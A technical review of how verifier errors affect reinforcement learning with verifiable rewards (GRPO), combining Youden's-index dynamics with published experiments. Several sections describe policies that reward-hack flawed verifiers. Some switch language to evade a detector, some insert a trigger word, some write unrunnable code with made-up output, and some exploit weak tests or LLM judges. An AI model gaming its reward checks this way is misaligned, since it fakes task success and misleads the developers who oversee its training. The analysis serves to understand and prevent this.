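Small groups weaken the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. A group of eight with one accepted response has a standard deviation of 0.33, the smallest possible value above zero. GRPO therefore can't strengthen rare successes as much as the large-group equation implies. With groups of eight and *p* = 0.9, Davis and Recht's formula gives a relative speed of 0.40 for the verifier that makes only false positives and 0.53 for the one that makes only false negatives. The speeds in the table, 0.30 and 0.69, differ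 in the same direction but by much more.

Many small groups also carry no signal at all, because every response in them has the same reward. If rewards are independent, the probability of this in a group of size *G* is:

*q*^*G* + (1 − *q*)^*G*

With eight responses at *p* = 0.9, the probability that all get the same reward is 43% with a perfect verifier, 66% with the verifier that makes only false negatives, and 1% with the one that makes only false positives. The share of groups with varied rewards is therefore a poor guide to a verifier's quality. It is highest for the verifier that makes only false positives, yet training with it is slowest because most of the variation it adds is noise. Larger groups help when successes are rare. With the verifier that makes only false negatives, increasing the group size from 8 to 64 would reduce the share of groups without a signal from 66% to about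 4%.

The true share is probably higher than the formula gives. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) cites evidence that groups without a signal occur more often than independence predicts. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, filters out these groups. This saves computation but can't recover a success that the verifier rejected.

Even groups with a signal give noisy updates. Rad and colleagues estimate that random fluctuations around the average path shrink in proportion to 1/√*G*, so halving them takes groups four times as large. Rare successes make the noise worse. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) explains that when a group has a single accepted response, the positive part of the update comes from that response alone, without any averaging. If the verifier accepted it by mistake, that whole part reinforces an error. A positive J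 guarantees progress on average, but with rare successes and small groups, a short run may not come close to the average.

### Why a KL penalty changes the endpoint

The equation so far leaves out GRPO's penalty for drifting away from the reference model, which is usually the model before training. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Rad and colleagues add it to their equation as a pull towards the reference model's error rate, *p*_ref. The strength of the pull is β:

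d*p*/d*t* = −η(J/σ)*p*²(1 − *p*)² − β*p*(1 − *p*)[log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − log(*p*_ref/(1 − *p*_ref))]

The bracket is zero when the policy's error rate equals the reference model's, and grows as the two separate. Training now settles where the reward and the penalty balance, at an error rate strictly between 0 and 1. If J is positive, the policy ends up more accurate than the reference model but still makes some errors. If J is 0, it returns to the reference model's accuracy. If J is negative, it ends up less accurate, but the penalty keeps its error rate below 1. As β shrinks towards zero, the balance point approaches the endpoint that training would reach without a penalty.

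A verifier's errors now affect the final accuracy as well as the speed. The table gives the equation's solutions for a prompt that the reference model answers correctly 20% of the time, with η ten times as large as β.

| Verifier | J | Correct at the balance point |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 87% |
| Only false positives | 0.5 | 79% |
| Only false negatives | 0.5 | 70% |
| Uninformative | 0 | 20% |
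| Misleading (TPR 0.4, FPR 0.6) | −0.2 | 13% |

The second and third verifiers have the same J but different endpoints, again because of σ. Most responses are correct at the balance points, and false negatives slow learning more there.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reached a similar result by solving for the best possible policy in each round of GRPO, given the penalty and the previous round's success rate, instead of following small updates. With no verifier errors, repeating this leads to a success rate above the reference model's. In each round, the odds of a correct response are the reference model's odds multiplied by e^(1/(βσ)), apart from a small constant that keeps σ above zero. With random errors, the gap in expected advantage is J/σ instead of 1/σ, so the multiplier becomes e^(J/(βσ)). This is above 1 when J is positive, 1 when J is 0 and below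 1 when J is negative.

The two analyses agree on the direction of learning but not on its size. The reward's effect weakens when correct responses are rare in Rad and colleagues' analysis, but not in Mroueh's. The percentages in the table therefore illustrate the first equation and are not forecasts for a real training run.

Rad and colleagues also state that there is only one balance point for any positive β. Their proof sketch doesn't establish this, and their equation produces counterexamples. With a perfect verifier, a reference model that is correct 0.5% of the time and an η ten times as large as β, the push and pull balance at accuracies of about 2%, 14% and 40%. The middle point is unstable, so a policy that starts just below 14% falls to 2% and one that starts just above it climbs to 40%. Training that starts from the reference model stops at 2%, even though the verifier makes no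 errors. On very hard prompts, the endpoint can therefore depend on where the policy starts, as well as on J and β.

### Why a prompt the policy never solves stays unsolved

If *p* is 1, the right-hand side of the original equation is zero for any J. Every response is incorrect, so a perfect verifier rejects them all and no group provides a learning signal. A verifier with false positives produces varied rewards, but training on them only moves probability from one incorrect response to another.

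A language model rarely gives any response a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability has much the same effect. If one response in 10,000 is correct, about one in 1,250 groups of eight contains a correct response. The verifier may reject that response, and if it accepts it, false positives in the same group dilute the update. Davis and Recht conclude that reinforcement learning on correct answers can't progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce any. A better verifier does not remove this limit. Somebody has to supply a correct response, make the problem easier or train the model on something else first.

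The equation doesn't cover the last option because it treats each prompt as if it had its own policy. In a real model, training on easier problems can raise the chance of solving a harder one, because both depend on the same parameters. A prompt that never contributes a signal may therefore still become solvable during training.

### What the derivation assumes

The most important assumption is that the verifier's errors are random, meaning that the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the response is correct. Every incorrect response then has the same chance of acceptance, so the policy can't raise its reward by choosing one mistake over another. But if the verifier always accepts one particular mistake, the policy can raise its reward by making that mistake more often, even when J is positive over all responses. Later evidence on failures with a positive J mostly concerns errors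 of this kind.

The formulas for groups also assume that the verifier's errors on different responses are independent. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* notes that Rad and colleagues' analysis and other theoretical work on verifier noise make the same assumption. Correlated errors mainly affect how many groups provide a learning signal and how noisy the updates are. The expected reward of a correct response still exceeds that of an incorrect one by J, so the average direction of the update does not change if rewards are not divided by the standard deviation.

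The equation also treats prompts as independent, each with its own J. A verifier with a J of 0.8 over a whole dataset may have a negative J on some prompts, for instance where the tests reject every valid solution but accept some faulty ones. The equation predicts that accuracy falls on those prompts and rises on the rest. In a real model, prompts share parameters, so training on one also affects others, and the equation doesn't predict how far the damage or the improvement spreads.

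The worked figures assume that the verifier's error rates stay fixed. If the rates change, the equation still applies at each moment with the current rates, so the sign of the current J sets the direction of learning. If J declines from 0.8 to 0.3 as the policy changes, learning slows but continues. If J falls below 0, accuracy starts to fall. Measuring J before training therefore establishes only the initial direction.

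The derivation also assumes small steps and responses freshly sampled from the current policy. In practice, GRPO may update several times on the same responses, which is when its probability ratios and the cap on them matter. Rad and colleagues show that the ratios and cap affect the average update only by terms proportional to η², which become negligible as η shrinks. With larger steps, the cap can take effect and the policy can overshoot the path the equation describes, so the result has to be tested in training runs.

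## Do training experiments with random errors bear this out?

Rad and colleagues tested their equation by training a model on Python problems with a deliberately unreliable verifier. The policy was Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model that solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. They trained it on 10,239 problems and measured its accuracy on 594 others. A test suite decided whether each program was correct, and a random draw then set the reward. A correct program earned 1 with probability TPR, and an incorrect one earned 1 with probability FPR. Training used GRPO with groups of eight and no KL penalty, and lasted 1,410 steps, or two passes through the data. They ran each setting with five random seeds.

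The last two columns of this table, which aren't in the paper, give the learning speed that the theory predicts at the starting accuracy, relative to a perfect verifier. The first of the two is for very large groups, and the second is for groups of eight.

| J | FPR | FNR | Final accuracy | Gain, as a share of the gain at J = 1 | Predicted speed, large groups | Predicted speed, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
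| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −1.58 | −0.07 | −0.08 |

The direction of learning matched the sign of J. Accuracy rose clearly in every run with a positive J, barely moved at 0 and collapsed at −0.1. The gain of 0.6 points at J = 0 is about four validation problems, which is small enough to be drift.

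The sizes of the gains also fit reasonably well, at least for positive J. The large-group formula predicts the same speed for the run at J = 0.7 and the run at J = 0.3 with only false negatives, but the J = 0.7 run gained almost twice as much. The calculation for groups of eight puts all the runs with positive J in the right order. The comparison is rough because it treats every problem as equally hard and uses only the speed at the start of training.

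### A collapse far faster than predicted

The result for the table's only negative value of J doesn't fit the equation at all. Accuracy fell from 12.8% to 0.16%, or about one problem in 594. With a J of −0.1, the equation predicts that accuracy will fall at roughly a fifteenth of the speed at which it rises with a perfect verifier. If 1,410 steps raise accuracy from 12.8% to 20.8% in the clean run, they should lower it only to about 12.4% in this one. Reaching 0.16% should take more than a thousand times as many steps.

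Part of the discrepancy may come from how the researchers measured accuracy. The evaluation took the model's most likely token at each step, so a modest change in probabilities could turn a right answer into a wrong one. But this would have had to happen on nearly every problem that the model used to solve.

Rad and colleagues tentatively suggest that truncated responses are part of the cause. A deteriorating policy may write longer responses, some of which would exceed the 4,000-token limit and get a reward of zero from the training software. Rad and colleagues count those zeros as extra false negatives, which would push J further below 0.

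A problem with this explanation is that a program that stops halfway is normally incorrect, so rejecting it is a true negative. Truncation lowers J only if the response would have been correct with more room. Also, other incorrect responses earned 0.6 on average in this run, so a reward of zero for truncated responses should have taught the policy to stay within the limit.

Another possible cause is that all prompts share the model's parameters. When wrong answers get more reward on average than right ones, a single habit, such as leaving out the code, raises the expected reward on every problem. The equation can't represent this because it treats each prompt separately. No comparable habit makes every answer correct, which would explain why a slightly negative J hurt the model much more than a slightly positive J helped it. Testing this conjecture would require sorting the failed responses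 by type. The run supports the prediction about direction but not the one about speed.

### Which error costs more at the same J

At J = 0.3, runs with only false negatives reached 16.0% and runs with only false positives reached 14.6%. Rad and colleagues conclude that false negatives are more tolerable in this setting. They connect this result to their argument about the two rates at which error declines late in training, 1/*t*² and 1/*t*.

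That argument predicts the opposite result. The verifier with only false positives never rejects a correct response, so it should have the faster 1/*t*² decline. The argument also applies only when the policy is almost always right, but these policies still failed on at least 84% of the problems.

The speed formula accounts for the gap. At 12.8% accuracy, it predicts a speed of 0.52 for the verifier with only false negatives and 0.23 for the other. With groups of eight, the predicted speeds are closer, at 0.33 and 0.27. The observed shares of the clean gain were 0.40 and 0.23, a difference that falls between the two predicted differences.

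The same formula predicts that false negatives do more harm than false positives once the policy solves over half of the problems. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, an ICML study, trained two smaller Qwen2.5 models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) on the grade-school word problems of GSM8K and found that false negatives did lower accuracy faster. The two results are compatible if the models could already solve most of the GSM8K problems they trained on. Neither result supports a general rule about which error is worse.

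### Flips shared by a group and flips of single responses

Rad and colleagues drew each error independently. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared independent errors with errors that a whole group shares. They trained several models on 374 problems from MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with three tests each, and used 90 for validation. The reward was the share of tests that a program passed, with a fixed penalty of 0.25 for a response without a code block. They flipped test results from pass to fail and from fail to pass at the same rate, *f*, so J is 1 − 2*f*.

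The main experiment inverted every test result for an entire group of 16 responses at once. The scores below are for Qwen3 8B, averaged over two fixed evaluations near the end of training. The model scored 0.487 before training.

| Groups inverted | J | Late score | Change from clean, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.890 | – | – |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
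| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

At J = 0.4, the policy kept about 95% of the clean run's improvement, far more than in Rad and colleagues' experiment at J = 0.3. Longer training probably explains much of the difference. Plesner and colleagues' runs went through their small training set about 33 times, compared with two passes for Rad and colleagues, so a slower run had more time to catch up. They also drew new flips each time a problem came up, which let errors on the same problem average out.

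At a flip rate of 50%, the four runs ended far apart, with a standard deviation of 0.339, as we would expect from drift. However, J was 0 only for the test results. The researchers never flipped the penalty for missing code, so the policy could still learn to produce a code block.

The result changed when the flips applied to smaller units. At a flip rate of 10%, J is 0.8 in every noisy row of this table:

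| What flips together | Qwen3 8B, best | Qwen3 8B, final | GLM4 9B, best | GLM4 9B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean) | 0.900 | 0.884 | 0.905 | 0.884 |
| All results in a group | 0.891 | 0.883 | 0.900 | 0.895 |
| One test, for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.881 | 0.891 | 0.869 |
| All results for one response | 0.864 | 0.863 | 0.866 | 0.835 |
| Each result separately | 0.854 | 0.852 | 0.875 | 0.864 |

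Flips that varied from response to response lowered the best score by 3.0 to 4.6 points, while flips shared by the group lowered it by at most 1.4. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the pattern appears in both models.

The way GRPO computes advantages may explain this. Inverting a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage but doesn't change the standard deviation, so the average advantage is exactly J times the clean one, provided no response incurs the penalty for missing code. Flipping one response changes both the standard deviation and the ranking within the group.

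The difference should be greatest late in training, when many groups contain only correct programs. Inverting such a group gives every response a reward of 0, so all advantages are still zero. If only one of the 16 responses is flipped, it gets an advantage of −3.87 and the other 15 get +0.26, although all 16 are correct. With a 10% flip rate for whole responses, at least one response is flipped in 81% of all-correct groups. The resulting updates have no consistent direction, but they keep disturbing a policy that has nothing left to learn from the problem.

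A wrong answer key also affects a whole group, but it affects the same problem in the same way on every pass, so the errors never average out. The whole-group result therefore doesn't show that wrong keys are harmless. Plesner and colleagues say that their flips don't model persistent blind spots and that their results don't establish a general tolerance threshold.

The experiments also varied false positives and false negatives separately, but their design can't show which is worse. For each group of responses, one random draw determined whether all passes became failures, and another determined whether all failures became passes. If only one of these changes happened, every response had the same reward, so the group gave no signal about correctness. If both happened, the advantages changed sign. Swapping the two error rates doesn't change how likely each of these outcomes is, so any difference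 in results between the swapped settings is due to chance.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its score peaked at 0.704 early in training, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges recognized over 90% of passing results, but the smaller one had lower precision. Each judge was used in only one run and assessed a different policy's responses, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Still, the smaller judge harmed performance much more than random flips at a rate of 30%.

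### A collapse with a positive J

Lv, Xie and colleagues (*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, 2025) flipped rewards by question and used PPO instead of GRPO. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 when 40% of questions had flipped rewards, compared with 75.85% without flips. J was only 0.2 over the whole dataset, yet the model made about 95% of the improvement it made without flips. At a flip rate of 50%, where J is 0, it didn't learn.

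The starting score was only 4.82%, so much of the gain may have come from learning to finish answers and format them as expected. A policy can learn this from a weak signal because it applies to every question. The final score may therefore overstate how well a policy can learn mathematical reasoning from noisy rewards.

Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a flip rate of 30%, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning at that value. Part of the reason may be that all the verdicts on a question were flipped together. At any one update, J is −1 for the flipped questions and 1 for the others, so the average of 0.4 describes neither group, and training on the flipped questions can make the model worse at the rest. If correct answers then become very rare, training has few left to reinforce.

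But the same kind of noise left Qwen2.5-7B almost unharmed, so the harm depends partly on the model being trained. Plesner and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B was unstable even without added noise. On MBPP, it reached 0.658 and then fell to 0.505 by the end of training. A model that can lose its gains even with accurate rewards is a poor candidate for training with a noisy verifier. The losses in *Noise-corrected GRPO* also depended strongly on the model. Gupta and Joshi put them at between 0.2 and 30.7 points before correction.

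### Gains from rewards that carry no information

A verifier that accepts every response with probability 0.5 has a J of 0, so the policy should drift. But according to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Shao and colleagues showed in 2025 that models such as Qwen2.5-Math could become substantially more accurate when trained with random or even incorrect rewards.

The incorrect rewards are harder to reconcile with the theory. If the verifier accepts only responses that match a particular wrong answer, its TPR is 0. Its J is then negative if the policy ever gives that answer, so accuracy should fall.

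One explanation is clipping, GRPO's cap on the credit for changing a token's probability. With random rewards, positive and negative advantages cancel on average, but the cap can treat them differently. Plesner and colleagues showed that when a group's rewards are inverted half of the time, the average push is zero while a token's probability ratio stays within the permitted range, but outside the range the cap leaves a push back towards it. Rad and colleagues could neglect clipping because its effect is proportional to η², but when J is 0 the main term in their equation vanishes, leaving only small effects like this one.

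*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over responses. This can raise accuracy without information from the verifier. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% over many wrong answers. If it concentrates on its most common answer, it will be right more often.

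Whether this helps depends on how strong the model already is. A model whose most common answer is wrong would become more consistently wrong. Rad and colleagues' run at J = 0 fits this account, since it used clipping and gained only 0.6 points on problems the model usually failed.

The rival explanation is contamination, meaning the model saw the benchmark's problems before the experiment and memorized some of the answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this field to contamination, and tests random rewards, inverted rewards and rewards for matching a common wrong answer. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* examines the model's internals and argues that spurious rewards activate shortcuts to memorized answers. It counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. But a model could also start answering correctly because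 its entropy fell, so this criterion partly assumes the conclusion.

In response, *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports that none of its training datasets appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This is some evidence against contamination, but the list may not reveal every copy of a problem, and the benchmark could be contaminated even if the training problems aren't.

The explanations could both be true. A memorized answer may already be one of the model's more likely responses, and lower entropy would make the model give it more often. Contamination could then be one reason a model appears strong on a benchmark. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to test whether the gains persist on newly written problems and whether they persist without clipping.

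Researchers also disagree about the size of the effect. Plesner and colleagues describe a 2026 paper by Zhu and Kang as a rebuttal showing that noise does hurt. Zhu and Kang also found correct answers among supposedly wrong labels, so an experiment on "incorrect" rewards may contain more information than its designers intended. According to Gupta and Joshi, labels taken entirely from the model's wrong answers lowered the MATH-500 score by 9.0 points in Zhu and Kang's experiment.

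None of these explanations requires the policy to learn correctness from a random reward, so the gains don't refute the rule about the sign of J. But they make rising accuracy weaker evidence that a verifier works. A developer can check whether a gain comes from the verifier by training the same model on random rewards and seeing how much of the gain remains. Lv and colleagues' experiment passes a version of this check, because Qwen2.5-7B learned at a flip rate of 40% but not at 50%, where the reward is random.

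### What a finite budget changes

"Rate, not fate" applies to training that continues for as long as necessary. Rad and colleagues stopped after two passes and say they take no position on where the curves would have ended. Accuracy was still 2.2 points below the clean result at J = 0.7, and 4.8 to 6.2 points below it at J = 0.3. Their experiment shows that noise slows learning, but not that the noisy runs would have caught up.

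*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* increased the number of responses per prompt to test whether more computation closes the gap. The gap persisted, and the benefit of extra responses diminished sharply. The researchers conclude that verifier quality and computation aren't interchangeable.

This contradicts Rad and colleagues' statement that more responses or more steps would speed progress towards the same endpoint, but it doesn't directly test their equation. In the equation, a verifier with a lower J needs more updates, whereas larger groups mainly make each update less noisy. Once groups are large enough, adding responses should therefore help little, as the study found. A direct test would continue the noisy run until its accuracy levelled off.

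Training for more steps may not be enough either, because real policies don't improve indefinitely. GLM4 9B's clean score on MBPP fell from a best of 0.905 to 0.884, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell much further. If a policy starts to deteriorate after a certain amount of training, a run that learns at a fifth of the speed may never reach the clean run's peak. The equation doesn't include such a decline, so it can't predict this shortfall.

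Under a finite budget, then, noise does change the outcome, by an amount that depends on how early clean training levels off. If it levels off well before the budget runs out, as it did for Qwen3 8B, random errors shared by a group can leave final accuracy almost unchanged at J = 0.6, but if it is still improving at the end, any slowdown also lowers final accuracy. A developer who plans to compensate for a J of 0.5 by training for twice as many steps should first check that the policy remains stable for that long with the best verifier available.

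## How can training fail when Youden's index is positive?

J is an average over the responses that the policy currently produces. If training makes the policy repeat a mistake that the verifier always accepts, the false positive rate rises and J falls, even though the verifier still gives each response the same verdict.

Suppose 20% of a policy's responses are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of those. Another 1% use a faulty shortcut that the verifier always accepts, and the remaining 79% contain other mistakes, which it always rejects. The FPR is 0.01/0.80, or 0.0125, so J is 0.9 − 0.0125, or about 0.89, which is higher than for most of the verifiers discussed so far. But if the shortcut displaces every other incorrect response during training, the FPR rises to 1 and J falls to 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, which a measurement taken before training would not show.

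### Why a rare shortcut may not spread

The shortcut earns a reward of 1, while a correct response earns 0.9 on average, so it might seem bound to take over. Whether it does in practice depends on how often the policy already uses it. Suppose, for simplicity, that the policy has one logit for each of the three types of response. The average push on a logit is then proportional to that type's share of responses, times the amount by which its average reward exceeds the overall mean of 0.19:

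- correct responses: 0.20 × (0.90 − 0.19) = 0.142
- shortcut: 0.01 × (1.00 − 0.19) = 0.008

Each shortcut response has a larger advantage than a correct one, but the policy samples correct responses 20 times as often, so their logit rises about 18 times as fast. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works through a simpler case in which the verifier always accepts both types, and the more common type becomes even more common relative to the other.

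The table follows the average updates for a single prompt from two starting points. The verifier is the same in every row.

| | Correct | Shortcut | Other mistakes | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare shortcut, start | 20% | 1% | 79% | 0.89 |
| Rare shortcut, later | 93% | 0.7% | 6.7% | 0.81 |
| Rare shortcut, much later | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.44 |
| Common shortcut, start | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.53 |
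| Common shortcut, peak accuracy | 25% | 52% | 23% | 0.21 |
| Common shortcut, end | 0% | 100% | 0% | −0.1 |

When the shortcut starts at 1% of responses, its share rises briefly to about 1.3% and then shrinks. J falls by half while the policy becomes almost perfect, because the shortcut makes up a growing share of the few mistakes that remain. A falling J therefore doesn't prove that the policy is exploiting the verifier. The shortcut's share of responses would eventually grow again, since it still earns slightly more reward than a correct response, but this would take hundreds of times as many updates as the initial learning.

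When the shortcut starts at 30%, accuracy improves a little and then falls towards zero. The decline begins while J is still about 0.2. The rule that the sign of J sets the direction of learning fails here because the verifier's errors aren't random.

A real policy is less predictable than a model with three logits. If the same shortcut works on many prompts, each of them pushes the shared parameters in the same direction. On a prompt that the policy never solves, there are also no correct responses to compete with the shortcut. If the policy uses a shortcut 1% of the time, a group of eight responses has about an 8% chance of containing it, and training strongly reinforces a response that is the only one accepted in its group. A dataset full of problems that are too hard could therefore make a shortcut more common when easier problems would have eliminated it.

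### Errors that depend on the response

A systematic error, unlike a random one, depends on something besides correctness, such as the answer's format or whether it contains a keyword. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, and a systematic false positive is exploitable if the policy can learn to trigger it.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the effects of these errors on arithmetic problems, for which they could always compute the true answer. They used DAPO to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each run lasted 500 steps, with four responses to each of 64 new problems per step. They set the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% with an accurate verifier. Then they added one kind of error at a time.

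Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% mostly delayed learning, as the theory predicts. A verifier that rejected correct answers containing a common piece of mathematical formatting had the same effect, because the models stopped using that formatting and then learned normally. In an extreme version, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Its FNR began close to 1, so J began close to 0, but accuracy recovered after a longer delay. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language.

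False positives had more varied effects. One verifier accepted any answer within a set relative error of the true one. By about step 50, it accepted almost every response, so most groups no longer provided a learning signal and accuracy stopped improving.

Other verifiers accepted any response that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with an accurate verifier, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". Models trained with "Certainly" opened with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly. Those trained with "python" didn't just add the word to their usual answers, but wrote code that they couldn't run and made up its output. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, one response reported −33.054.

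These verifiers never rejected a correct answer, so their TPR was always 1 and J could not fall below 0, even during the collapse to 0.6%.

Training can fail despite a positive J if the policy shifts towards responses that the verifier wrongly accepts. Suppose 10% of responses use code, and 2% of those are correct. The other 90% reason in words, and 22% of those are correct. The verifier accepts every response with code but only the correct responses in words. Overall, 20% of responses are correct, the true positive rate is 1 and the false positive rate is 0.098/0.80, or about 0.12, so J is 0.88. J is 1 for responses in words and 0 for responses with code. However, responses with code receive an average reward of 1, compared with 0.22 for responses in words. The policy can therefore raise its reward by switching to code, and if it switches completely, its accuracy falls from 20% to 2%.

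The policy could also raise its reward by reasoning better in words, so the outcome depends on whether this reasoning or the use of code increases faster. The more common the code is at the start, the more likely it is to predominate.

### Which triggers do the most damage

Egashira and colleagues used a trigger's "conditional advantage" to measure how well it fits the real task. They score the untrained model's responses with a perfect verifier, compute each response's advantage within its group, and average the advantages of the responses that contain the trigger. In the invented example, the conditional advantage of code is roughly (0.02 − 0.20)/0.4, or −0.45, so responses with code are much worse than average. "Certainly" did far less damage because the habit it encouraged was compatible with correct reasoning.

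They then did a separate training run for each of many three-token triggers. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and common triggers with a positive one led mostly to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative advantage usually faded, since the policy learned to avoid the bad responses that contained them. Rare triggers with a positive advantage spread alongside correct responses and also led to a plateau.

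In Gupta and Joshi's summary, the drop in accuracy follows the trigger's conditional advantage multiplied by its initial frequency. This product is a useful first estimate of the danger, because a harmful behavior matters more if the policy already produces it. But a rare trigger with a positive advantage can still hold accuracy down, even though its product is small. The candidate triggers also came from sequences in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's responses, so the experiment didn't test a shortcut as rare as the 1% in the first example.

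A verifier with a higher J can also train worse models. Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that tolerated small relative errors and changed it to accept near misses on only one side of the true answer. The new verifier accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, so its J was higher at the start. But it trained worse models, particularly with OLMo, probably because they learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently. When the verifier tolerated errors on both sides, the errors had no preferred direction.

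A verifier with an initial J near 0 caused only a delay, while verifiers with low initial false positive rates caused a plateau or a collapse. The experiments used artificial verifier errors on simple arithmetic, and real verifiers may have several faults that interact. Still, the results show that a verifier with a higher initial J isn't always safer to train on. Gupta and Joshi's survey also describes policies that learned to exploit the weaknesses of LLM judges during training.

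### Answer keys that repeat the model's mistakes

An incorrect answer key causes a systematic error on one problem. J for that problem is negative if the policy ever gives the key's answer. For example, if the policy gives the correct answer 40% of the time and the key's wrong answer 30% of the time, the TPR is 0, the FPR is 0.3/0.6 and J is −0.5. If the key contained a random number that the policy never gives, J would be 0. A wrong key therefore lowers J most when it contains a mistake that the policy often makes.

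Such keys are common when developers use a model to label its own training data. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied them by using Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own wrong answers as labels. Removing the labels that turned out to be correct left 12,769 problems. They trained the model on these with GRPO in groups of 16 and compared it with a model trained on accurate labels.

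The drop in MATH-500 score grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. With only wrong labels, the model also scored 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 points lower on AMC, two mathematics competitions. Zhu and Kang attribute this to a loop of confirmation bias, in which the model earns reward for the flawed reasoning it already favoured and explores less. The model's entropy fell by 9%.

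Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. The model trained on wrong labels did better than the untrained model with one attempt, but up to 6.1% worse with several. Training had made its answers more consistent but reduced the range of problems it could solve.

The improvement on a single attempt is surprising, because J was negative or zero on every problem and the theory predicts that accuracy will fall. Formatting is again the likely explanation, since a model that Zhu and Kang rewarded only for putting its answer in a box did as well or better.

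Labels chosen at random did much more damage, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started. J doesn't explain this well, because the model would rarely match a random label, so J should be only slightly negative. Part of the reason may be that dividing by the standard deviation gives a large advantage to a lone response that happens to match a random label.

Zhu and Kang also tested mistakes made by people. They took 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries, and found that 372 needed correction. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. This is better evidence about ordinary practice than the results with artificial labels, because these errors weren't designed for an experiment.

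### How an average hides prompts with a negative J

J can be high overall but negative on some prompts. For example, if J is 0.9 on 90% of a dataset's prompts and −0.2 on the other 10%, and the policy is correct equally often on every prompt, the overall J is 0.79, which would probably satisfy a developer.

A more extreme case is possible if the verifier is more lenient on easy prompts. Here the policy gives equal numbers of responses to easy and hard prompts:

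| Prompts | Responses correct | TPR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 0.85 | 0.95 | −0.10 |
| Hard | 20% | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| All together | 50% | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

The overall J is 0.38, although J is −0.1 on every prompt. Most correct responses are to easy prompts, where the verifier accepts almost anything, and most incorrect responses are to hard prompts, where it rejects almost anything. The overall J is positive because the verifier's verdicts reflect how easy the prompt is, but on any given prompt it accepts incorrect responses more often than correct ones. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so it would lower accuracy on both easy and hard prompts.

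Something similar may happen with real judges. In a side experiment, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* tested whether two strong language models could tell their own faulty programs from their own working ones when all the programs had passed a weak test suite. They did only slightly better than chance. For 78% to 85% of the faulty programs, there was no working program for the same task, so even this small success may have come from recognizing which tasks had weak tests.

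Developers can look for this problem by calculating J for each prompt, or for groups of similar prompts if there are too few responses to each. They can also calculate J for each type of response, such as answers with and without code, but this can miss problems that only show up when the types are compared. In the "python" example, neither type had a negative J, and the damage came from the difference in their average rewards. A more useful check there is whether the verifier gives a higher average reward to a type of response that is less often correct.

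### A leaky test suite that did little harm

Systematic false positives don't always lead to exploitation. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* tested this with the errors of a real test suite. Its author chose the main comparisons and the criteria for judging them before collecting the data, which made it harder to pick a favourable result afterwards.

The experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks with GRPO, in groups of eight and without a KL penalty. In five runs, a program earned a reward if it passed the original tests, about three per task. In the other five, it had to pass a separate set of about 105 generated tests per task. All runs lasted 400 steps and were otherwise the same. The final models were all scored with the larger test sets on 292 tasks they hadn't trained on.

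The original tests were systematically weak, since a wrong program that passed once would pass every time. They accepted wrong programs often enough to raise the average training reward by 8.37 points. If the larger test sets define correctness, the published rates imply that J was still about 0.8.
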